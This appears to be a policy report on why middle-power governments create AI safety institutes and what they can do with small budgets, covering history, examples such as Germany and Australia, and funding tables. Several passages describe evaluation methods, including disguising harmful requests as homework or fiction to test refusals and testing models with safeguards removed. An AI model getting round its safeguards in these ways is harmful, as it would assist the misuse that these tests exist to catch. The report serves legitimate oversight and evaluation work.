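# National AI safety institutes in middle powers: why they are created and what they can do on small budgets

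## What an AI safety institute is and which countries have one

An AI safety institute is a technical government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found an evaluation body of some kind in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions. By the paper's definition, none of the twenty has a company that trains the most capable models. Most governments with an institute therefore test foreign companies' products but can neither license nor tax those companies.

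### Frontier models, evaluations and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about virology, whereas older AI systems did one job, such as reading X-rays. The companies that train frontier models, known as frontier developers, are nearly all American or Chinese. A frontier model from 2023 is far behind the frontier in 2026, and a test that was hard enough then may now be too easy to be useful.

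The risks of general-purpose AI models are hard for existing regulators to handle because the models have so many uses. Schwab and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities arise when a developer trains a model and pass to every product that runs on it, but may not show in any one product. A medicines agency that inspects a diagnostic chatbot, for example, has no particular reason to check whether the underlying model could also help someone write malicious code.

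An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. In a simple test of cyber capability, testers might build a small practice network with a known weakness, connect the model to it and instruct the model to fetch a file from inside. They run the task many times and record how often the model succeeds and how far it gets when it fails. To test the safeguards, they give the same request to the version that the public uses, first openly and then disguised as homework or a scene from a novel, and count the refusals. A model that breaks into the network easily but refuses every disguised request is dangerous mainly if somebody finds a way to remove the safeguards.

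According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the UK institute's early tests examined whether a model could make cyberattacks easier or supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that has both harmful and useful applications. They also examined whether a model could carry out sequences of actions on its own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round its safeguards with tricks called "jailbreaks". A more demanding design, the human uplift test, measures what a model adds to what a person could already do without it. This comparison matters because a model that only repeats what is in a textbook may add nothing to the danger.

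### From a British taskforce to an international network

The institutes began with a British taskforce. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus its work on the most advanced models, and in September renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November, the last day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. According to the government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its job was to prevent "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to test new models, including open-source ones, before and after release. Its remit initially ranged from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI.

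The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Three months later, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their existing or planned institutes in what became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They committed only to promoting the "safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI", and each was free to decide what that meant for its own institute, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 overview by the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Governments and companies at Seoul also made a more specific promise. By the French summit of February 2025, they would develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks unless mitigated, although nobody yet knew how to set such a threshold. The Network first met in November 2024,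 according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's official page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

The UK and US institutes and the Network have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The UK body became the AI Security Institute in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from safety. The Network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

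Dropping the word "safety" does not necessarily mean a large change in the work. When the US standards agency also dropped it from the name of the industry consortium it had set up alongside the institute, it gave the consortium six task groups, which still include testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, and chemical and biological security. Canada has kept "safety" in its institute's name. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute has taken a new name, very like the Network's, but the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), which dates from October, still calls it the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

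### The first-wave model

Araujo and colleagues studied what a "first wave" of institutes, those of the UK, the United States and Japan, had in common. All three are part of government. Araujo and colleagues think this probably helped them negotiate access to leading models, because a company that refused might later be compelled to give it, and may also have given them access to sensitive information from other agencies. All three are also technical bodies. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of models on human feedback, and the UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving, another well-known safety researcher. The institutes concentrate on safety as governments defined it at Bletchley, which meant above all misuse of the most advanced models and loss of control over them, while ministries remain responsible for general AI policy.

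None of the three can regulate. Araujo and colleagues see this as an advantage because the institutes avoided the procedures and political fights that come with enforcement, and could stay small and quick. Schwab and colleagues, writing two years later, stress the drawback that an institute can find a serious problem in a model and have no means of making the developer change anything. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on whether developers cooperate voluntarily.

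The first-wave institutes do research, work on standards, and cooperate with other governments and with industry. Evaluations connect these activities. Research produces tests, and a test that gives repeatable results can become the basis of a standard procedure, which governments can then share and cooperate on. Each line of work also includes more than testing. The UK institute, for example, does research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

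The institutes work at different stages of this chain. Araujo and colleagues placed the UK and the United States upstream, where researchers invent the tests. They placed Japan downstream because its institute had announced that it would do no research and development and planned to adopt evaluations from partner institutes. They expected the same of the EU and Canada, given their resources, talent and access to the leading companies. This distinction may be especially useful to a country with little money, which can decide whether to have an institute separately from whether to invent new tests.

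Critics had already objected by then that a narrow focus on safety might crowd out attention to fairness, bias or national competitiveness, that an institute might duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, and that the close relations with industry that make testing possible might compromise the testers' independence. The typology also needs some caution, because its first-wave model partly describes what three governments intended. In October 2024 only the UK had published substantial work on concrete evaluations; the American entry was based largely on plans and the Japanese one on a description of the institute's role.

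### Bodies that depart from it

The EU AI Office differs most from the usual model. It enforces the EU's AI Act, which covers the whole European market, and it also does the work of an institute, with a unit for AI safety and a seat in the Network. The Centre for Future Generations concluded in 2024 that it was not really an AI safety institute. The Centre noted that more than 104 days after its launch the office had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist, whereas the British taskforce had published its first progress report within 81 days. This comparison covers only the first months of each body, so it is little evidence of how a regulator performs once it is running. However, of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body in the survey by Schwab and colleagues, only the EU has one that can act on its findings.

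Singapore designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as its national institute in May 2024. Its remit is wider than safety, and the Centre for Future Generations expected it to have to balance safety against innovation and AI adoption. France gave innovation more weight from the start. Araujo and colleagues wondered whether the French approach would start a second wave of institutes concerned with AI's benefits as well as its dangers, which might appeal more to developing countries. India looked like a candidate because the debate there centred on health, education and agriculture.

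Canada's institute began by dividing its work in an unusual way. It pays for academic research through CIFAR, an independent research organisation, and runs government-directed projects, including joint tests with foreign partners, with the National Research Council. More recently it has moved towards the first-wave pattern. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced in June that the government would expand the institute's ability to run "transparent evaluations of AI models", and a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the research council had been advertising for a frontier-model evaluation function.

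South Korea has a binding AI law, but its institute does not enforce it. Myuhng-Joo Kim, the institute's executive director, describes it "not as a regulator but as a sherpa" in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026).

### What counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have long used the term "middle power" without agreeing on a definition. They usually consider a state's material and military strength, its regional influence, its conduct in multilateral institutions and how its diplomats describe it. By those criteria, France and the UK would normally rank above middle powers because they have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

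Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power by its position in the AI economy. It is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models as companies create them, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some control over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. Earlier writers on AI had reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth criterion because it excluded countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers, and Brazil and Chile, whose legislatures took up AI bills before several G7 members did. The resulting group is very mixed, with scores from 3.42 (Kenya) to 8.15 (France) on their composite measure of economic weight, defence, computing resources, diplomacy and other factors.

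Under this test, a jurisdiction has a frontier developer if any company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. The two boundary cases are Cohere in Canada and Mistral AI in France. Both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put them below the threshold. Those estimates could be wrong, and a single larger training run could put either company above it. The threshold is ten times the 10²⁵ operations above which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk, so a French model could fall under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models while France still counted as a country without a frontier developer.

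Whether the UK counts as a middle power is debatable. Schwab and colleagues include it, which makes sense if Google DeepMind's models are attributed to its American parent company. The case is weaker if the models are attributed to the place where the researchers work, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The UK institute also has far more money than the others. But the UK is like the other middle powers in that its government has no more legal power over a Californian developer's training run than the Canadian government has.

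### The bodies in late 2026

The table below covers the seven bodies that analysts could already describe in some detail in 2024, and includes later changes of name and host. The most important change is in Britain, where the government announced in July 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, that the institute would move from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and the cabinet. The Canadian launch date comes from the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). For Japan, Singapore and France, the table gives the host and task as of 2024.

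| Body | Founded | Host | Main task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Cabinet Office | Testing frontier models before and after release | UK government; Cabinet Office |
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Department of Commerce | Evaluations and standards | Araujo and colleagues; FedScoop |
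| EU: AI Office | First half of 2024 | European Commission (DG Connect) | Enforcing the AI Act, including its rules for general-purpose models | Centre for Future Generations |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Examining evaluation methods and preparing standards | Araujo and colleagues |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | 2022; institute since May 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Research on testing and safe model design | Araujo and colleagues; Centre for Future Generations |
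| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Funding and conducting safety research, joint testing | Government of Canada; Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| France: AI Evaluation Center | By 2024 | Inria and the national metrology laboratory (LNE) | Developing evaluations and the infrastructure for them | Centre for Future Generations |

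Other countries took longer to settle their plans. South Korea, Australia, Germany and Italy all signed the Seoul agreement, but the Centre for Future Generations left them out of its 2024 comparison because they had announced so little. Germany was cautious at first. When Sunak launched the British institute, the German government said that it was "interestedly taking notice". By the end of July 2026, Schwab and colleagues could list institutes in South Korea, Australia, Germany and India, as well as an evaluation body in Switzerland. None of them had enforcement powers. The survey did not cover Italy. The Korean institute works on evaluation methods and measurement, and signed its agreement with the Canadian institute in July 2026. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has dealt with Canada on AI safety.

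Schwab and colleagues record no evaluation institute in Kenya, but a bill before a parliamentary committee would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner with enforcement powers. If the bill passes, Kenya will have created a regulator without first creating an evaluation institute. The survey includes a body only if a law or policy document names it, so it would omit an institute that no such document mentions.

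## Why countries without frontier developers create one

Governments with no frontier developer to supervise have had to justify an institute on other grounds. Ministers usually give several reasons at once, from protection against dangerous models to economic growth. Some of these reasons are much weaker than others and would justify hiring a few analysts but not building a laboratory.

### Judging models the country depends on

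The case for a German institute starts from the country's dependence on foreign models. German companies and public offices use these models, and criminals can use the same models to attack them. The government learns what a model can do either from its developer, which has a product to sell, or from a foreign government, which chooses what to pass on. A ministry deciding whether to warn the banks or keep a product out of its own offices therefore wants its own staff who can test the model.

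This argument became urgent in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, found security flaws in various programs, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades. The German government at first had no access to the model, according to a news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung, *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. When Germany's National Security Council approved an institute that June, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said its experts should quickly test models such as Mythos and advise the government on them. The EU was also seeking access to frontier models for cybersecurity tests, but The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* found no official word of successful cooperation with Anthropic or OpenAI.

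Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, wants such a body to run systematic tests with reproducible results, on which the government can base decisions. It also wants the body to report regularly on the state of frontier AI to the Chancellery, the National Security Council and the ministries responsible for digital affairs, the interior and defence. These reports would let defence and digital officials start from the same account of what current models can do.

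The argument from dependence is weakest in assuming that an institute will get to test the models that worry the government, because founding an institute does not oblige developers to give it access. In late October 2026, almost five months after the decision, Germany's cybersecurity agency was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had run no tests of its own, according to mobiFlip's *250 Millionen Euro für sichere KI, aber keine Kennzeichnungspflicht*. The argument is therefore strongest for models that anyone can buy or download. Testing the restricted models that first caused the alarm also requires the developer's consent.

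### Reading other people's results

Australia's ministers put more weight on advice. Announcing the institute at a press conference, Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, said that it would test and monitor models and advise on regulatory reform and gaps in the government's own capability (*Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, 2025). Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, added that any rules written now would be out of date in six or twelve months. On this view, AI policy needs continual revision, so a government needs permanent staff who follow the technology and can tell each department what has changed.

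A government needs such people even if it leaves all the testing to others, because test results are easy to misread. Martin Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026) explains that evaluators often test a model in a deliberately permissive environment, with weaker safeguards, extra tools and an open internet connection. The result indicates what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards, which may be far more than an ordinary customer could get from it. An official who misses the difference may raise a false alarm. Wählisch also notes that companies can report that a government tested a model without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was adequate, so an official may be wrongly reassured.

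The need for people who can judge others' evaluations is probably the strongest reason to create an institute, since it does not depend on early access. It justifies only a small institute, however, because a few experienced people might be enough. The main argument for having them run some tests as well is that people who have never run an evaluation will struggle to find the mistakes in someone else's.

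### Harms that foreign testers may miss

Testers look for harms that matter to the government that funds them. An institute in London has little reason to check how a model answers in Hungarian or Swahili, or what it could do to a payment system that only one country uses. If nobody else checks, the country concerned will find out about a problem only after it has harmed people.

Germany's reason was similar but concerned systems more than language. According to a statement from the ministries, summarised in dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, the institute is meant to judge the opportunities and risks that AI models create for Germany. The public debate there had been about attackers using Mythos against the country's financial system. A British test on a practice network can show that a model is good at breaking into networks, but not whether German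 banks run software with the weaknesses it exploits.

Language becomes more important where a country builds on foreign models. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that countries with under-resourced languages adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to local needs. Each adapted model is in effect a new product that foreign institutes probably haven't tested. But this kind of work requires knowledge of domestic systems more than access to frontier models, and existing agencies may already have that knowledge. Germany's cybersecurity agency was doing some of this work before the country had an institute.

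### A place in international talks

Both governments also want a say in common rules. Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für KI* (2026) reported that the German government said its institute should increase its exchanges with foreign counterparts and work towards uniform standards. Ayres wanted Australia to lead in developing "global norms". The reasoning is that institutes that test models together end up agreeing on how to test them, and that their procedures may later become standards. Countries that took no part would then have to accept them. Status is another motive. Bitkom welcomed Germany's decision as drawing level with Britain, the United States and France.

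However, both countries already had a seat. Australia had joined the Network about eighteen months before it announced an institute, and the German cybersecurity agency had represented Germany at an international meeting on AI standards in Seoul the previous December. An institute may give a country something to contribute at such meetings. Britain's institute, for example, attracted interest by doing testing that others could not. It evaluated Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after this work. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security* (2026) also reported her plan to work with France, Germany and Canada.

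### Trust, talent and industry

The argument from trust is that people who fear AI will resist it at work and avoid it elsewhere. If a public body checks the models, people have better reason to trust them, so they use AI more and the economy gains. Ayres came close to this argument when he presented the institute as part of a plan to capture AI's economic opportunities and keep Australians safe. Asked about finance workers who feared AI without guardrails, he said that experience with social media had shaped Australians' scepticism, but that they were still "big adopters" of the technology. If so, distrust is not slowing adoption much, and an institute can do little to speed it up. An honest institute will also sometimes have to publish findings that reduce confidence in a product.

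A better version of the argument is that officials without expert advice may not be able to tell serious risks from minor ones, and so may restrict too much. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations about the Australian institute, warns that such officials could "inadvertently crush a huge industry". It argues that technical advice allows lighter rules, whatever the public thinks of AI.

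The same piece also argues that businesses that test, validate and certify AI tend to gather where public institutions are strong, and that reputations in the field form early. A country that pays for a good institute now could therefore attract researchers and companies that would be harder to win later. The piece is advocating for a larger budget, and it offers no evidence that such businesses followed an institute in another country.

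Some German states acted as though they believed a national institute would attract talent. Saarland offered money for it, possibly including the institute's rent for a time, and presented the bid as part of the state's transition to a technology economy. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of the federal parliament spoke up for Dresden and Darmstadt. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) notes that Saarbrücken, Saarland's capital, already had a university, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, a national centre for information security and two Max Planck institutes. That suggests institutes instead go where the talent already is. The federal government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to be close to the ministries.

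### What the timing suggests

Almost all of these reasons were available in May 2024, when Australia and Germany signed the Seoul agreement. Neither government acted on them quickly.

Australia announced its institute in November 2025. Charlton described the announcement as delivering on the Seoul commitment, but the national AI plan probably explains the date better. The government was about to publish that plan, due by the end of the year, and the institute was to be part of it, while the Seoul commitment had not changed since it was made. Ayres named no particular model or incident as the cause. He expected the institute to be running early in 2026, with money from the mid-year budget update. The Pearls and Irritations piece, written after the first announcements about Mythos, described the institute as still being set up.

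Germany took even longer. Its National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs and the government created in 2025 to respond faster to crises, approved the institute on 8 June 2026, about two months after the UK institute had tested Mythos. Pralle and colleagues read the decision as concerned mainly with the cybersecurity challenges of advanced models, though it also implements the Seoul commitment. A group of researchers had already proposed a German institute with a broader remit in October 2025, but the emphasis on cyber risk and the fact that a security body made the decision both suggest that Mythos prompted the council to take up the idea.

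In both countries, the Seoul agreement seems to have mattered less because it was an obligation than because, when the government needed to show that it was doing something about AI risk, it had already promised a suitable institution.

### The German institute since the decision

The institute began as a "virtual" body, meaning it uses staff and powers that already exist elsewhere. Its core comes from two authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security, the cybersecurity agency, handles attacks and misuse. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and other networks and now leads enforcement of the EU's AI Act in Germany, handles unintended failures, such as a medical AI that misses a tumour. By early August this core was reportedly at work and in touch with partners in France and Britain and with the EU AI Office. The institute formally launched in Berlin on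 31 August under the name AISI Deutschland.

The government has said explicitly that the institute will not regulate, but developers may not believe this while two enforcement authorities run it. Pralle and colleagues worry that a company might withhold confidential information for fear that the Federal Network Agency would use it to ask the European Commission for enforcement action. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two authorities, and nothing about individual developers. They also favour turning the institute into a state-owned limited company, which could hire and spend more freely with the right legislation.

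Germany has not settled how wide the institute's remit should be. The government has announced a second phase in which the institute will cover more subjects, have more capacity and be required to pass security findings on to business and civil society. Bitkom wants it to keep to the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it also to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, health care and policing. The right remit depends on why Germany wants an institute. Bitkom's narrower proposal makes sense if the country mainly needs to assess models like Mythos for itself, while addressing public trust and harm in everyday services would call for something closer to the researchers' proposal, and probably for different staff.

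In August, OpenAI also entered a project in the parliament's lobbying register, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), to campaign for a German institute and offer its experience from abroad. A developer may well prefer a technical partner without enforcement powers to a regulator, so OpenAI's support does not show that the institute will be independent. It may, however, make access easier to negotiate.

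The German government had no concrete long-term plans for its AI safety institute's organisation, staff or finances, the parliament's news service reported on 27 October (Deutscher Bundestag, *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI*, 2026). It intends to build the institute up step by step. According to mobiFlip, it does not currently plan a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI, although a regular overview of frontier AI was one of the main things Bitkom had wanted from the institute.

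### The case against trying to influence the frontier

Some critics think middle powers' AI policy has the wrong aim. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that AI safety advocates treat middle powers as a means of changing how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that this strategy does not work.

Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act. He concedes that the safety chapter of its code of practice is an effective tool, but he expects that once a requirement becomes a real burden, the developer will enlist the US government against it and the EU will give way. He thinks diplomacy has done worse, and doubts that most of the powerful decision-makers on AI have even heard of the call for "red lines" at the United Nations. He credits the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest in one proposal about what real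 leverage would take, which is a threat by middle powers to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. But he argues that no group of governments with such different interests would stay united behind that threat.

He also expects matters to get worse. A country can most easily shape foreign products through its own market while the subject is obscure and mid-level officials settle the details among themselves. AI is no longer obscure, and the US government now watches closely for foreign rules that bind its companies. Meanwhile, the attempt uses up scarce talent at home and gives safety advocates a reputation for using their country's limited influence on a global cause.

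Leicht wants the institutes to work on national interests instead, especially how AI spreads through the economy and what harm it does there. Rich countries with slow governments will be attractive targets for criminals, so they need defences against AI misuse. If AI moves income from domestic workers to American companies, a middle power cannot tax those companies to compensate the workers as easily as the US government could. A government that feels cornered may do something rash, such as using its place in the chip supply chain to try to halt AI development.

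This argument seriously weakens one reason for creating an institute, the hope of steering AI development through international norms. It also weakens the case for testing unreleased models if the purpose is to make a developer delay or retrain them. But the pressure Leicht describes is mostly coercion through laws, treaties and threats. An institute that reports a flaw to a willing developer isn't coercing anyone, so the US government has little reason to object. Wählisch, however, doubts that voluntary cooperation changes much.

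Leicht's argument gives more support to the advisory functions. Planning defences against misuse requires knowing what models can do and how soon criminals will have them. In a second essay, *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht says that middle powers badly underestimate the speed of AI progress. He cites the Biden administration's plan to sort countries into tiers for exports of advanced chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split the EU between tiers, yet in his account it drew no meaningful public reaction from the countries affected. Visits by the heads of AI companies do not help, because officials suspect a sales pitch and some come away more sceptical. He concludes that awareness needs "actual local work". A national institute is one obvious place to do that work, although Leicht also warns that having a new AI strategy unit does not mean a government is prepared to act.

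### Spending the money on something else

Another objection is that a middle power has better uses for its money. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, proposes four ways for such a country to gain more control over AI.

One option for a country without frontier developers is to specialise. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Dutch government bargaining power. Chatham House advises countries to find one or two such niches and concentrate investment there. They must also keep control of what they build. Chatham House counts Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind as a major strategic loss for the UK. A second option is to align with the United States or China, as the United Arab Emirates has done by trading capital and energy for access to American models and data centres.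 This leaves the smaller country exposed to every change in its partner's policy. Countries that want neither can share resources in a bloc such as the EU, or hedge, as Japan does, by combining several foreign suppliers with domestic systems where independence matters most.

Specialising may weaken the case for an institute. A country that puts its money into one or two niches has less left for a laboratory covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. It may not need a laboratory to get access to models either, since it could trade a scarce capability for a developer's guarantee of long-term access, as Chatham House suggests. Evaluation could itself be the niche, which is roughly what advocates of a larger Australian institute have in mind. But other countries are building up the same expertise, and nobody holds a position in testing like ASML's in chip-making.

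Alignment and hedging, by contrast, both require some of an institute's skills. Chatham House advises aligned countries to keep enough technical capacity at home to "integrate, monitor and evaluate foreign AI systems", so that they still have options if the terms of the partnership get worse. A hedging country has to compare suppliers and make sure it can replace one with another. Under either strategy, a country needs people who can examine the products its government is about to buy, but it doesn't need to invent new tests for the most dangerous capabilities. Either an institute or a good procurement agency could examine those products.

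### The free-rider question

A government that accepts the need for evaluations may still wonder why it should pay for them. When the UK institute publishes a finding that a model can break into computer networks, every government can read it for free. Methods can be shared the same way, and in April 2026 Kendall promised that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models that July. A small country could save money by relying on the work that Britain and the United States fund.

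The strongest argument for creating an institute is that a country relying on another country's AI tests sees only the results that country chooses to release. Pralle and colleagues point out that, until its own institute is fully built, Germany's ability to anticipate AI risks depends substantially on what partners abroad are willing to share. Some findings will stay secret for good reason, since a detailed account of how a model attacks a network would also help attackers. A foreign institute's priorities can also change. When the US institute was renamed, its mission shifted to put more weight on national security, innovation and American competitiveness, and any foreign government that had relied on its tests had no say in the change.

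But a new institute can only fill the gap if it gets its own access to the models, and even the UK institute has had trouble with that. A country might pay for its own institute and still depend on its partners for access to the models it worries about most. The reply is a stronger argument for testing models that are already on sale or free to download.

Another reason to create an institute is that other bodies have limited remits. This applies even in the EU, where the AI Office already evaluates general-purpose models. The AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's impact on the Union market, while national security remains the responsibility of each member state. A model that endangered one country's power grid might therefore matter much more to that country than to EU regulators. However, a cybersecurity agency could assess such risks without a new institute. France's National Institute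 for AI Evaluation and Security is a compromise that brings together four existing organisations without creating a separate legal entity.

A second institute can also check the first one's findings. Testers who need a company's cooperation have a reason to soften their criticism of it. Wählisch suggests that the German institute could help authorities challenge assessments by companies or foreign institutes. If two teams independently reach the same result, a minister can rely on it more. But the second team needs the same cooperation and probably has less to offer in return, so it may be even more reluctant to offend the company. Wählisch also warns of overlapping research and competing assessments if nobody divides up the work.

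Finally, governments may share more with partners that can offer something in return. This seems plausible for confidential findings, where trust and technical competence matter, but the German case offers little support so far. British and French officials were talking to the German institute in its first weeks, before it had published anything of note. Britain also has its own reason to share, since Kendall wants middle powers to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate.

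The free-rider objection is therefore strongest against an institute that would run the same general tests on the same models as the British institute, only later and with fewer people. It is much weaker against one that interprets those tests for ministers or examines systems that no foreign body will look at. To tell the two apart, Wählisch proposes counting how often an institute's work led a company to change a model, helped an authority prevent an incident, improved the defences of critical infrastructure or produced a testing tool that others adopted.

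## Budgets, staff and what the money buys

The national institutes outside Britain whose budgets are public have roughly US$5 million to US$10 million a year. The UK institute has about US$88 million, and in October 2026 the government promised it more. The smaller sums can probably pay for ten to twenty specialists, but they leave little for computing, grants and outside experts, which seem to take up most of the British budget.

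### What governments spend

Published figures are hard to compare because some cover one year, some cover several, and others are one-off setup grants. According to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, the UK institute got £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The Indian Express reported a total of £360 million. That total probably goes back to 2023, because it is close to the sum of the £240 million and the initial investment of over £100 million recorded by the Centre for Future Generations.

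HM Treasury announced another £120 million in October in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying what period it covers. The money would raise the annual budget to about £106 million if spread evenly over three years, or about £96 million over four. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, which had lobbied for the increase, treats it as new money in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

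Australia's institute has A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in the first financial year, according to *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's report on a Senate hearing. Weatherall (2026) gives A$29.4 million in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*. The Senate figure is probably the better one, and the difference is only A$125,000 a year, less than the cost of one specialist.

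The Canadian total is less certain. The institute began with C$50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. In September 2026, CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported that the institute had received C$50 million in the recent national AI strategy. If that is new money, the institute's total has doubled. The strategy may have repeated the original commitment, since the sums are identical, but the government had also promised in June to expand the institute's testing, which would be hard to do without more money. The table counts only the original C$50 million.

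| Body | Money announced | Per year | Per year in US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Multi-year: £240m in 2025. Period not stated: £120m in October 2026 | £66m before the October increase | $88m | Mint; HM Treasury |
| United States | Annual | $10m | $10m | The Indian Express; Mint |
| Canada | Multi-year: C$50m over five years from 2024 | C$10m | $7m | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
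| Australia | Multi-year: A$29.9m over four years | A$7.5m on average; A$3.5m in the first year | $5m on average; $2.4m in the first year | Dudley-Nicholson |
| Singapore | One-off: S$50m in 2022 | About S$10m | $8m | Centre for Future Generations; Weatherall |
| EU | One-off: €46.5m for setting up the AI Office | Not stated | Not stated | Centre for Future Generations |

The US dollar figures are approximate. The sterling rate comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million. The Australian rate, about 70 US cents, comes from comparing Weatherall's figure of A$460 million for the UK institute with Mint's £240 million, assuming both refer to the same money. The Canadian conversion assumes a rate of 72 US cents.

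Weatherall puts Singapore's budget at about A$11 million a year. That is close to S$10 million at the exchange rate implied by The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts the same £120 million into S$205.2 million. The 2022 grant would come to S$10 million a year if Singapore spread it over five years, so both figures may well be for the same money.

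Japan, France, South Korea and India are missing from the table. The Centre for Future Generations described Japanese and French funding as unclear in 2024, and neither it nor Weatherall gives a figure for South Korea or India. Japan's institute is housed in an existing agency and France's draws on four existing organisations, so those bodies' accounts may include much of the cost.

Staff figures are even harder to find than budget figures. The Indian Express reported that the UK institute had roughly 100 employees, but this is not an official count.

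How long the funding is guaranteed also matters. Congress decides the US centre's funding each year, which the Centre for Future Generations thought made it more vulnerable to short-term politics. The UK government had committed to maintaining its institute's yearly funding until 2030. Engineers considering a move from a company to government will probably care about that difference.

### Where a budget goes

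Pay takes up a small part of the British institute's £66 million budget. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Indian Express. If all 100 employees earned that much, salaries would come to £14.5 million. Adding half as much again for pensions, equipment and office space brings the total to about £22 million, a third of the budget. The staff count is rough and may be too low, but even with 150 employees, the same calculation would leave about half the budget for other things.

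Computing is likely to be one of the largest of these other costs. Testers in London used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts in an attempt to make it explain how to make anthrax, and developers normally charge for every prompt and answer. An open-weight model has no such charge, but the institute must buy or rent the chips to run it. Failure First, an AI safety research project, expects that for the foreseeable future the Australian institute will need developers' infrastructure to run its own "white-box" evaluations of frontier models, which examine a model's internal workings.

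Secure facilities are expensive for a small team because their cost hardly depends on its size. Eight testers who handle a confidential model or instructions for a weapon need much the same locked rooms, separate network and security clearances as thirty would. A small institute can save money by borrowing space from a cybersecurity or intelligence agency.

Spending on expert contractors is easier to scale down. An institute that tests for biological risks twice a year needs a virologist for a few weeks and can pay by the day, though it still needs someone on the permanent staff who knows what to ask.

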